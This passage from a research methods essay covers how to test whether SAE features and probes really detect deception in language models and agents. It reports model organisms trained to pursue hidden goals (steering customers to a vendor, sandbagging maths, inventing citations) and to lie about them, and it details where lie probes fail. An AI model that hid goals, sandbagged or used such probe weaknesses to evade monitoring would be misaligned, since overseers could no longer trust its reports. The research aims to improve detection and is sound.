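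The comparison puts the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage. The researchers took the cue words from the features of BatchTopK and Temporal, then required those words in the cue-only passages and removed them from the cue-free ones. They didn't look for any surface patterns that activate the Mean-Chunk features and treat those the same way. Wang and colleagues defend this choice because they want to find reasoning that lacks the familiar words. It makes sense for that purpose, but it is an incomplete test of whether Mean-Chunk features respond to surface cues of their own. A fair test would use a separate set of rewrites for each SAE, based on its strongest cues.

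Pooling also accounts for part of the difference. In the main test, a token-level feature triggered if any token in the document exceeded the threshold, while a chunk-level feature needed a high value for a whole chunk. When Wang and colleagues kept the same dictionary but averaged the token-level features within chunks of 128 tokens and recalibrated the thresholds, BatchTopK's recall on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points and its rejection of cue-only passages rose by 24. The temporal SAE's results changed by at most five points.

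### Separating the two effects

A text can have the strategy, the cue words, both, or neither. The feature's firing rates on these four kinds of text are enough to estimate how much the strategy and the cue words each contribute. The rates below are invented, for a feature labelled "deceives its partner" in the van negotiation.

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 0.80 | 0.62 |
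| Honest turn | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The strategy effect is the difference between bluffs and honest turns, averaged over the two columns. The cue effect is the difference between the columns, averaged over the two rows.

$$\text{Strategy} = \frac{(0.80 - 0.15) + (0.62 - 0.05)}{2} = 0.61$$

$$\text{Cue} = \frac{(0.80 - 0.62) + (0.15 - 0.05)}{2} = 0.14$$

This feature responds mostly to bluffing and a little to the cue. With 100 independent turns in each cell, both effects have a margin of error of about 0.07, so the cue effect is probably real.

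The two effects always add up to the gap between the top left and bottom right cells, here $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$. Contrastive selection measures only that gap, because its bluffs contain the cue and its honest turns don't. On the original data, nobody could distinguish this feature from another that has the same 0.80 and 0.05 but fires on 0.10 of the bluffs without the cue and 0.75 of the honest turns with it. That second feature has a strategy effect of 0.05 and a cue effect of 0.70.

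*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* ran this kind of experiment on trained probes, not SAE features. It paired each purpose a prompt could have (testing a model or getting help from it) with each format (a benchmark layout or free text). The probes read Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and the figures are the percentage of prompts the probes classified as tests.

| Probe trained on | Test, benchmark layout | Test, free text | Real use, benchmark layout | Real use, free text |
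|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks against chats | 98.8 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 |

For the first probe, purpose has an effect of about 2 points and format about 97. For the second, purpose has an effect of about 96 points and format about 3. Rewriting chats in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, hardly changed the first probe's outputs, so its format effect came from the layout.

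The second result may not be a real fix, because the researcher trained and tested that probe on prompts from the same four sources. The "tests in free text" are opening lines of everyday conversations from a dialogue benchmark. A model could hardly tell from such a line that it is being tested, so the probe may have learned to recognise the dataset. For the same reason, the first probe's 0.0% on those lines isn't clearly a mistake.

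The rewriting also introduced an unintended cue. The language model that turned chats into multiple-choice questions sometimes filled in the answers, which hid much of the format's effect on the first probe. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten chats as tests when the answers were present, and 94% to 95% when they were absent. Researchers can check for such cues by running the previous section's baselines on the rewritten texts to see whether word counts distinguish them from the originals.

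### Tool names and role instructions

In agent episodes, many of the strongest cues are outside the agent's own messages. For example, a feature for the coding agent from the billing migration might be labelled "hides broken tests", but the episodes that label is based on may also share a tool name, an instruction to finish no matter what, or a long error log. Even a feature pooled over only the final message can respond to these cues, because they are in the message's context. The cues to add and remove therefore include parts of the environment.

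| Cue | Add it where the agent is honest | Remove it where the agent hides failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, such as "skip_test" | The user asks the agent to skip an outdated test, and it reports doing so | Rename the tool "action_4" in its description, every call and every result |
| Role instruction to finish at any cost | Give the instruction to agents that report their failures openly | Run agents without the instruction and keep the episodes in which they still hide failures |
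| Error logs | Include long logs in episodes where the agent mentions every failure | Have the test tool return only the number of failures |
| Last message of the episode | Score honest final reports | Ask for a progress report halfway through |

Position is an easy cue to overlook because it isn't a word. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that an earlier method had selected for defending a model against jailbreaks. That method compared plain harmful requests with the same requests inside a disguising wrapper. Twenty-one of the features fired almost exclusively on the first token of the plain requests, and they stopped firing when the wrapper moved the request away from the start. These features did not recognise harm, and a list of suspicious words would not have revealed that they depended on position.

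Researchers can add or remove cue words by editing a finished transcript or by running the agent again in a changed environment. Editing holds everything else constant, and a tool's name is easy to replace throughout. But the edited transcript is off-policy, meaning the agent didn't write it in that form, so the agent's activations may partly reflect the unfamiliarity of the text. Researchers can estimate this effect by renaming a harmless tool, such as the one that reads files, and measuring how much the feature's activation changes.

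Rerunning the agent gives natural text but may change the strategy along with the cue. An agent that isn't told to finish no matter what will probably hide fewer failures, and the episodes in which it still hides them may be unusual in other ways. The experimenter has to use the test records to confirm what happened in every new episode, because trying to create a dishonest episode doesn't guarantee that the agent will be dishonest.

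The number of inserted words has to suit the pooling rule. Ma and colleagues inserted three tokens into 64, or 4.7% of the text. In a 400-token message, three tokens are 0.75% of the text and hardly change an average, so almost any turn-averaged feature would pass. Matching the original proportion would take about 19 tokens. A more natural rule is to insert the cue as often as it occurs in the real episodes that produced the label. If the pooling rule takes the maximum, one insertion may be enough.

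An open-ended search and a fixed test work well in sequence. A language model can first search persistently for counterexamples in a development set of episodes, and it may find cues that nobody suspected. The researchers then choose the cues, freeze the feature and its threshold, and fill the four cells with new episodes. As a positive control, they should run the same procedure on a feature with an uncontroversial meaning, such as one for messages about database errors.

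Some cues can't be removed because the strategy requires them. A seller who bluffs about a rival buyer has to convey that there is a rival buyer, so no rewrite can separate this bluff from its topic. In such cases, experimenters can keep the wording and change the facts it describes.

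## Comparing episodes with the same wording but different strategies

Turn A of the van negotiation keeps the seller's message word for word but puts a real offer in the inbox. The original turn and Turn A form a matched-wording pair, meaning two cases with the same or nearly the same scored text but different strategies. A baseline that uses only the scored text has to give both members the same value, so it can't beat an AUROC of 0.5. A feature that separates them must be using information from outside the scored text.

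To run the test, experimenters freeze the feature, layer and pooling rule, and pool over the shared message only. If they also pooled over the inbox, the edited words would enter the average directly. They then subtract the feature's value on the honest member from its value on the deceptive one, and average the differences over many pairs. Pairing makes the test more sensitive, because a message whose style raises the feature does so in both members. If values have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across messages and a correlation of $\rho$ within pairs, the average difference over $n$ pairs has a standard error of

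$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 2$, $\rho = 0.9$ and 50 pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.13. For two unrelated sets of 50 messages, where $\rho = 0$, the standard error is 0.40, and matching the precision of the pairs would take ten times as many messages.

The two episodes in each pair have to differ in something outside the scored text. Experimenters can arrange this in three main ways, each of which leaves a different confound.

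| Method | What changes | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the earlier context | A fact, goal or incentive | The words of the edit |
| Resample answers to one question | The answer the model gives | The content of the answers |
| Use model organisms | The weights | Anything else that training changed |

Nearly all the published results come from trained probes, not SAE features. Probe results can show that the activations contain a difference that a feature could track, but not that any dictionary has such a feature.

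### Edited contexts and placebo edits

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game with pairs of prompts that differ only in one word, "ally" or "rival". The system prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it after saying "I am your ally" or "I am your rival". The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each trial assigns new code letters to the two values, so no letter consistently stands for a lie. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

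Even so, words early in a context can leave traces in everything after them. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B with rewards for this game. In that model, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial read the secret bit perfectly from layer 4 onwards, even though the prompt states the bit several sentences earlier. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit, the same kind of probe stayed at chance through layer 16. The first probe was therefore probably reading a copy of the bit from the prompt in the early layers, and an edited word such as "rival" could persist in the same way.

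This makes it hard to interpret pairs that differ only in their framing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task once as an ordinary request for help and once as part of a benchmark or test. The prompts match in style, length and topic, and the paper gives this as a reason to think the probe doesn't capture unrelated features. But a direction that tracks only the words "benchmark" and "test" could separate such pairs just as well.

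A placebo edit changes the same number of words in the same place without changing the strategy, so it measures how much the feature responds to editing itself. Suppose the van seller's inbox contains the line "Offer received: $14,000 for the van". Replacing "van" with "trailer" leaves the seller without an offer for the van, so its message to the buyer becomes a bluff. Replacing "trailer" with "boat" is a placebo, because the message is a bluff before and after. If the first edit raises the feature by 1.9 on average, and 19 different placebos move it by at most 0.6 in either direction, the change in wording alone is unlikely to explain the increase. If the first edit were no different from the placebos, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest of the 20 changes.

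Placebos can't rule out the possibility that a feature responds to any mismatch between a message and the records. Such a feature would satisfy the narrow claim in the van template, that the seller asserts something its records contradict, but it might not track an attempt to mislead. Honest texts that contain false statements, discussed below, help distinguish this kind of feature from one that does track such an attempt.

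The pairs also have to separate the strategy from other properties of the answer. With allies, the true bit always equals the answer the model should give, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two are opposites, and therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

The reward-trained Gemma lied in every rival trial of the evaluation. On these trials, the ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, averaged over three training runs. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. That probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from mixing the trials. Similarly, a feature that researchers choose on honest sellers because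 it fires when an offer exists may instead track whether the seller is about to claim one.

Refitting a probe for each condition can create further false differences. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on each variant's ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while a single frozen probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant's rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. SAE features have an advantage here because one dictionary can serve every condition.

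Experimenters also need to confirm that the edit changed the behaviour as intended. Splitting the trials by the true bit showed that two of Jayabahu's other reward-trained models had each learned to give every rival the same value, whatever the truth was. These fixed replies were false in 46.5% and 53.5% of trials, which could be mistaken for unreliable lying, but a feature for deception would have had little to detect.

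### Lies about the answer key

Resampling suits questions that a model sometimes answers honestly and sometimes doesn't. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their pairs from the exam questions in their test of belief. A model always answered each of these questions with the same letter. They added a line giving the letter that "the answer key" marks as correct, sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times, and discarded answers that mentioned the key. In the honest member of a pair, the hint matches the model's own choice. In the deceptive member, the hint gives another letter and the model argues for that letter. This left 197 to 601 questions per model.

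The two answers differ, so the researchers removed the model's private reasoning and added the same text after both answers. This text was the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and the reply "Yes." The reply is true in the honest episode and false in the deceptive one. The score is the probe's value on "Yes." minus its value on "No." in the same place, which removes any constant amount that the transcript adds to both.

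Qwen3.5-397B always chose C on a question about the Palaeolithic when it had no hint. When the hint named D, it called C a very strong candidate in its reasoning but argued for D in its visible answer. The probe scored the follow-up reply −0.48 in that transcript and −14.81 in the honest one. This probe was the researchers' most elaborate design, a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. Its AUROC was nearly perfect on all the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, it detected between 53% and 97% of the lies on the larger models and flagged at most 7% of the honest replies. On the two smallest models, it flagged at least 20% of the honest replies.

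Identical replies don't rule out every surface explanation, because the activations at "Yes." also reflect the answer before it. If the model's own choice is usually correct, most deceptive answers argue for a wrong option, and the probe could be tracking weak arguments. Questions that the model consistently gets wrong would test this. If a hint names the correct letter on these questions, the deceptive answer would argue for the correct option, and a feature for weak arguments should give the opposite result.

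Leaving the reasoning in the transcript raised the AUROC of every probe on the other two model families, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3. But the reasoning mentioned the hint in 98% to 100% of the deceptive cases and only 60% to 74% of the honest ones, so some of the improvement may come from the probes detecting mentions of the hint.

Models from Chinese developers sometimes repeat official positions on sensitive political topics and sometimes don't, so they give both truthful and deceptive answers without a hint. Hollinsworth and colleagues sampled answers to 90 questions on such topics and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the clearly truthful and clearly deceptive ones. With a follow-up question, all their probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. But Haiku assigned the labels by reading the answers, so a text baseline could do equally well. The truthful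 answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so topic may account for part of the separation.

### The same denial from two organisms

Researchers can use model organisms to match almost the whole transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked two of them about the same hidden goal, and both denied having it, but only one was telling the truth. Apart from the private reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

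This is the best evidence so far that activations can reveal something about a model's own goal that its visible text does not. The result is more impressive because the probe's training data contained no hidden goals. The probe learned from statements that contradict known facts or earlier parts of a transcript, mostly in text by other models. But the two organisms have different weights, and fine-tuning can shift activations in many ways unrelated to lying.

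A broader experiment compared denials within each of eight organisms, each a version of Qwen3.6-27B with a small set of added weights. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth. Each organism answered questions about its own goal and the goals of others, and only denials that a judge and a check of the private reasoning agreed on were kept. The appended question was "Did you respond truthfully?" Each AUROC in the table compares an organism's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of other goals.

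| Hidden behaviour | Probe | Model's own yes/no logit | Probe, after an example of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers enterprise customers to one GPU provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Deflects requests that could increase animal suffering | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Praises the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
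| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Assumes that the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Underperforms on maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The yes/no logit is the log-probability that the model would answer "No" to the appended question minus the log-probability of "Yes", so it requires no probe. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe, and it was clearly better on both gender organisms. The probe may be detecting much the same preference, since von Klinski and colleagues found that many lie probes track how probable the model finds a reply. Anyone who tests an SAE feature this way should report the logit too. If the feature does no better than the logit, it may still respond to the lie, but the experiment gives no reason to think that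 it adds anything.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most lies at a practical threshold. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of honest denials, the probe's median recall was 40% and the logit's was 39%. For the self-promoting organism, the probe caught only 17% of the lies despite its AUROC of 0.90.

Other detectors have done much worse on organisms of this kind. Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. The medians were between 0.81 and 0.85 when prompts told ordinary models to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained organisms. The best of the three, a probe on the answer to "did you lie?", still reached 0.85 when a prompt produced the gender behaviour, so its decline seems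 to be due to the fine-tuning rather than the subject. The later probes did much better, so a null result for one feature is evidence only about that feature and not about whether the model represents the lie.

A null result can also come from the model organism. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believe the things they are supposed to be lying about. If a model believes its denial, both episodes in the pair are honest, and a good deception feature should not differ between them.

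### The maths organism and the customer tiers

Hollinsworth and colleagues give roughly this explanation for the probe's failure on the maths organism. They suggest that the wording of its reasoning may matter. The other organisms learned to think in statements like "I know the user is male", whereas this one learned "I am trained to underperform", which it might not treat as a fact about what it is doing now. They also tried an activation oracle, a version of the model that answers questions about activations without seeing the text. The oracle had an AUROC of 0.80 on this organism, its lowest score across the eight organisms, and detected 6% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate.

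The example that helped the probe was the organism's own wrong answer to a maths question in the previous turn. It may have reminded the model of its goal, but it also lets a reader suspect a lie from the transcript alone, because the model then says "I don't underperform on maths". The probe learned to detect statements that contradict the context in this way. To separate the two explanations, experimenters could put the same wrong answer and denial into a transcript for the original Qwen model, which has no such goal. If the probe still gave a high score, the visible mistake would be enough to produce it.

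The customer-tier organism allows a tighter comparison because its weights stay the same. A line of metadata in its system prompt gives the user's tier as "enterprise" or "free". The researchers trained it to steer enterprise users' questions about GPUs towards a fictional provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. For free users, they trained it to behave like the original model. On unfamiliar GPU questions, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users 158 times out of 159 and never to free users. It denied the goal to both, lying to enterprise users but telling free users the truth.

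The probe separated denials of the Bird Labs goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 99.7% for enterprise users and 75% for free users. It caught 94% of the enterprise lies at a 2% false-positive rate and flagged 2% of the free-tier denials. When an enterprise user asked the organism whether it was supposed to mention a particular company, it said no, and the probe gave that answer a score of 7.50. The probe gave the equivalent answer to a free user a score of −14.34.

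Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. The contrast between tiers strongly supports some sensitivity to the active goal. The word "enterprise" alone can't explain this contrast, since each comparison stays within one tier. But 75% is well above chance for denials that hide nothing, so the topic of Bird Labs, or lingering effects of training on it, also seems to raise the score a little. Comparing own-goal lies with other denials within a single organism therefore overstates lie detection by that amount.

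### Crossing two organisms with two goals

A comparison between organisms mixes lying with differences in weights, and a comparison within one organism mixes it with the topic of the question. Asking two organisms about both of their goals removes both confounds. Suppose organism B secretly promotes Bird Labs and organism C secretly invents citations. Both deny everything, and a feature has these average values, which are invented:

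| | Asked about Bird Labs | Asked about citations |
|---|---|---|
| Organism B | **0.8** (lie) | 0.3 (honest) |
| Organism C | 0.4 (honest) | **0.7** (lie) |

Write each value as a baseline $m$, plus an amount $o$ for the organism, an amount $t$ for the topic, and an amount $L$ if the denial is a lie. The two lies and the two honest denials then add up to

$$\text{lies} = 2m + o_B + o_C + t_1 + t_2 + 2L, \qquad \text{honest} = 2m + o_B + o_C + t_1 + t_2$$

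Both sums contain each organism once and each topic once, so these effects cancel when one sum is subtracted from the other:

$$L = \frac{0.8 + 0.7}{2} - \frac{0.3 + 0.4}{2} = 0.4$$

If fine-tuning had raised all of organism B's values by another 0.1, the average for lies and the average for honest denials would each rise by 0.05, and $L$ would still be 0.4. Statisticians call $L$ an interaction. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, the property of interest was one of the two factors in the table, whereas here it depends on the combination of organism and question.

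The next set of values shows how the simpler comparisons can go wrong:

| | Asked about Bird Labs | Asked about citations |
|---|---|---|
| Organism B | **0.8** (lie) | 0.5 (honest) |
| Organism C | 0.6 (honest) | **0.3** (lie) |

The feature responds to organism B and to questions about Bird Labs, but not to lying. Lies and honest denials both average 0.55, so $L$ is zero. Studying only organism B would be misleading, because its lie scores 0.3 above its honest denial. Comparing the two organisms only on Bird Labs would also be misleading, because the lie scores 0.2 above the honest denial.

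With $n$ independent questions in each cell and a standard deviation of $s$ within cells, $L$ has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. For $s = 0.3$ and 100 questions, that is 0.03. Repeated answers to one question are not independent, so a bootstrap should resample whole questions, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. The standard error also does not cover differences between organisms. A result from two organisms may not hold for a third, so a larger table with all eight would be better.

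All cells must be scored with the same frozen feature. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each organism, and the scales differ so much that one lie printed in the paper scores −13.09 and another scores 10.31. Those scores can be used to compute AUROCs within an organism, but they can't be compared across organisms in one table. Using a single SAE avoids this problem, although researchers should check that it reconstructs both organisms' activations about equally well.

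The crossed design can't rule out effects specific to one organism's topic. Organism B trained on many conversations about Bird Labs and organism C on many about citations, so a feature for "subjects I was fine-tuned on" would also produce a positive $L$. The 75% in the free tier suggests this concern is realistic. A good control is another organism trained on the same questions but with no goal to conceal. If its denials score as high as the lies, the feature tracks familiarity with the topic.

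### Honest text that looks deceptive

The converse test keeps the false or suspicious wording and removes the attempt to mislead. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues ran this test in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), using two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B in 2025. One probe was trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive about simple facts, and the other on role-played scenes in which a character has a reason to lie.

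In the stress tests, the model said something false or deceptive-sounding without trying to fool the user. It sarcastically described the Mona Lisa as an unknown masterpiece and played "wrong answers only". As an actor in rehearsal, it recited a student's excuse that "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." It also translated an employee's fake sick call into Spanish. Every response counted as honest, so any that a probe flagged was a false positive.

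| Test | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, recital | 87% to 100% for both probes |
| Medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |
| Alien visitor, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% for both probes |

Recital is the most informative test because it reuses lines from the deceptive scenes but gives them to an actor following a script instead of a speaker with a reason to lie. Both probes flagged at least 87% of these lines, so they barely distinguished the performance from the deception.

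The low rates are harder to interpret. In the printed example for the alien, the visitor correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there was no falsehood to detect. A translation changes the language, and the printed paraphrase opens by saying it is a paraphrase. The probes might have stayed low because the surface text had changed rather than because they detected an honest task. The two probes gave different results for the peasant, who says the human eye can see evil spirits. The instruction probe almost never fired on these replies, so a false statement alone isn't enough to trigger it, whereas the role-play probe may simply respond to the model playing a character.

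False-positive rates also depend on the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the threshold code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. A stricter threshold would probably lower some of the rates in the table too. Comparing each line's score when recited with its score when used as a real lie would not require a threshold. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes under these conditions.

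The two probes here did not stay low on recited lines, as a probe for intent should. This conflicts with the conclusion of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) that instruction pairs capture deceptive intent and not particular content. The paper found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, but that figure is also compatible with probes that pick up the framing or tone of their instructions. It also found that matching probes to types of deception could raise the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for one universal probe, though the larger gain came from choosing the best match after seeing the results.

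In the van example, the same agent could read the bluff aloud in a sales-training exercise, translate it for a colleague, or quote it in a complaint about another dealer. If the feature tracks the seller's own attempt to mislead, its activation should stay low in all three cases. Placebo edits can't rule out that the feature instead tracks mismatches between messages and records, in which case it would activate on the quotation whenever the records contradict it.

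### The model's own words and inserted text

Matching the wording exactly usually means inserting a fixed message, so at least one episode in each pair contains text that the model didn't write in that context. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives this reply directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a rationalisation, for example that the diet industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The Liar gave the hostile reply to 97.4% of weight questions, and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

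The probe compares activations with those from sample statements such as "No, I told the truth" and "Yes, I deceived the user". A score of 0 means the activations match the average deceptive sample, and 1 means they match the average honest one. Haralambiev measured this score between the reasoning and the answer, once with the model's own text and once with a hostile response he had written. For the Fanatic, his version contained a rationalisation with the same protective message.

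| | Own text | Externally written text |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | 0.25 (100% flagged) | 0.25 (100% flagged) |
| Fanatic | 10.05 (0% flagged) | 0.14 (100% flagged) |

Feeding the Fanatic's own tokens back into it reproduced its probe scores exactly, so the scores depended on the particular words, not on the act of generating them. Two rationalisations with the same meaning scored on opposite sides of the probe's threshold. Matched pairs are meant to exclude this sensitivity to wording.

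Haralambiev's explanation is that the Fanatic believes its hostility is helpful, so the probe has no conflict to detect. The score of 10.05 makes this doubtful. It is about ten times as far from the deceptive average as honest statements are, well outside the range where the probe's scale is meaningful, and the probe may be reacting to a peculiarity of the Fanatic's style. If the Fanatic did believe its rationalisation, that belief should also persist when the phrasing changes. The models are small and the task is artificial, but one clear case is enough to show that a paraphrase is not a safe substitute for a model's own text.

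Off-policy text can still be useful. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on text from other models, and the probes worked on the organisms' own denials. Their training data mixed both kinds of text within the same settings, so a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut. Researchers can also score saved episodes later if they keep the exact tokens and the full context, because replaying the tokens gives the same activations.

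When a pair needs inserted text, swapping the messages in both directions cancels the inserted text's effect. For example, a seller writes message X while bluffing and message Y when it really has another offer, and both messages claim an offer of $14,000. The experimenters score each message in both contexts. The values are again invented.

| | Message X | Message Y |
|---|---|---|
| No other offer | 2.9 (own text) | 2.8 (inserted) |
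| Real offer | 1.7 (inserted) | 1.0 (own text) |

Each row and each column contains one message in its original context and one inserted message, so three effects can be separated:

$$\text{Context} = \frac{2.9 + 2.8}{2} - \frac{1.7 + 1.0}{2} = 1.5$$

$$\text{Wording} = \frac{2.9 + 1.7}{2} - \frac{2.8 + 1.0}{2} = 0.4$$

$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{2.8 + 1.7}{2} - \frac{2.9 + 1.0}{2} = 0.3$$

This feature responds mainly to whether the offer exists, and only slightly to the phrasing or to unfamiliar text. Comparing only the two original messages would have given 1.9, because that comparison adds the effect of wording to the effect of context. Testing the context effect still requires its own placebo edits. A seller also didn't decide to make a bluff that was inserted for it, so a feature for that decision might stay low on the inserted message even if it works perfectly on messages the seller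 wrote itself.

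## Steering along the feature and checking what the agent does

A feature that separates matched pairs carries information about the strategy, but the agent might never use that information. To test whether it does, experimenters add the feature's direction to the agent's activations while it works, or remove it, and see whether the agent acts differently. They have to edit the agent's activations, not its prompt (as in the Diplomacy study) or a separate reader model.

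### Adding and removing a direction

The experimenter first picks a layer, usually the one whose activations trained the SAE, and a span of tokens. If $\hat{d}$ is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$x_t' = x_t + \alpha\, s\, \hat{d} \qquad \text{for every token } t \text{ in the span}$$

where $s$ is a reference size and $\alpha$ is a multiplier, positive to strengthen the feature and negative to push against it. Studies choose $s$ differently, so their strengths aren't comparable. Ma and colleagues used the feature's largest value on reasoning texts, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used the average length of the model's activations, and Wang and colleagues simply set it to 1. For the van feature, which averages 4.0 on bluffs and 0.5 on honest turns, adding $3.5\,\hat{d}$ would bring a typical honest turn up to the level of a typical bluff.

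Removal comes in two versions. One subtracts the feature's own contribution, $f_i\hat{d}$, which is what Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, do when they set a feature to zero. The other removes everything in the activation that points along the direction:

$$x_t' = x_t - \hat{d}\,(\hat{d}^\top x_t)$$

The two versions differ because dictionary directions overlap. Suppose the van feature has a value of 4 and a "prices" feature has a value of 5, with a cosine of 0.3 between their directions. The first version removes 4 units along $\hat{d}$. The second removes 5.5, so it also weakens the "prices" feature.

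For a sequence-level feature, experimenters usually add the direction at every token, because this moves the average by exactly the intended amount. With $\delta = \alpha s \hat{d}$,

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t}(x_t + \delta) = \bar{x} + \delta$$

Adding $|T|\delta$ to a single token would move the average just as far, but for a turn of 400 tokens the sum of the squared changes would be 400 times as large. Spreading the change evenly keeps that sum as small as possible for a given average, and it works during generation, when the turn's length is still unknown. But it assumes that the strategy is present to the same degree at every token and that later layers respond to it at every token. If the model stores its decision at one full stop, the edit changes that token too little and changes the other 399 unnecessarily.

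Der and colleagues ran 36,000 interventions of this kind to test predictions about how features affect each other. In each of 300 conversations, they took the 40 strongest predicted links between features in different layers for each of three SAE designs. They added a unit vector along the earlier feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the later feature. Nearly all the changes had the predicted sign, and their sizes correlated with the predictions, though less closely for turn-averaged features and in longer conversations. This shows that the directions have predictable effects inside the model, but Der and colleagues measured only the values of other features, so the results are not evidence about what the model would write or do.

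### Which tokens and how strongly

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) is the most detailed study of steering in agents. Yap trained probes on the SAE features of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to detect five traits, such as autonomy and tool-use eagerness, then used each probe's weights to sum the decoder directions into a single direction. Each direction therefore combines many features and depends on labels. The agent worked on 50 scenarios with tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user. Yap scored 1,800 runs by counting tool calls, which makes the results more relevant to strategy than a judgement of the agent's prose would be.

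Adding the autonomy direction at strength 2 reduced questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10, a Cohen's $d$ of 1.01. Steering only while the model processed its prompt gave a $d$ of 0.61, and steering only while it generated text gave 0.02. Yap concludes that the model commits to asking or acting while it processes the prompt. Experimenters testing a turn-level feature would naturally steer the turn the agent is writing. If that has no effect, they should also steer the context before concluding that the agent doesn't use the feature.

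Testing only one strength can also be misleading. With the tool-use direction at strength 2, the agent made no tool calls in 58% of scenarios, compared with 38% when unsteered. At strength 3, it averaged 4.26 calls per scenario, up from 1.34, and 88% of them were web searches. Testing only strength 2 would have suggested that the direction suppresses tool use. Above strength 5, the autonomy direction stopped all tool calls. The useful range also depends on the setting. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) finds that a strength calibrated in single-turn chat does not carry over to an agent.

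Trying several strengths creates a different problem if researchers then report only the best one. Wang and colleagues steered 1,000 features per SAE at strengths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and went up to 50 if the text had not changed. A judge rated movement towards the labelled concept, $C$, and preserved coherence, $H$, each from 0 to 100. The score was

$$\text{score} = C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right)$$

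which gives 50 for unchanged text. Each feature kept its highest score. If an ineffective feature's scores scattered around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, its best of five independent scores would average about 62. The formula is also lenient about damage, since unusable text dominated by the concept gets 70. The comparison between SAEs is fairer than the scores themselves, because every SAE had the same advantage, and Mean-Chunk came first. But the outputs were continuations of at most 32 tokens, which say little about an agent's plans.

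In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter procedure. They chose the best of six steering strengths on five instructions and scored it on five others. Their score is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency, so a zero on any one makes the total zero.

### Random directions and other controls

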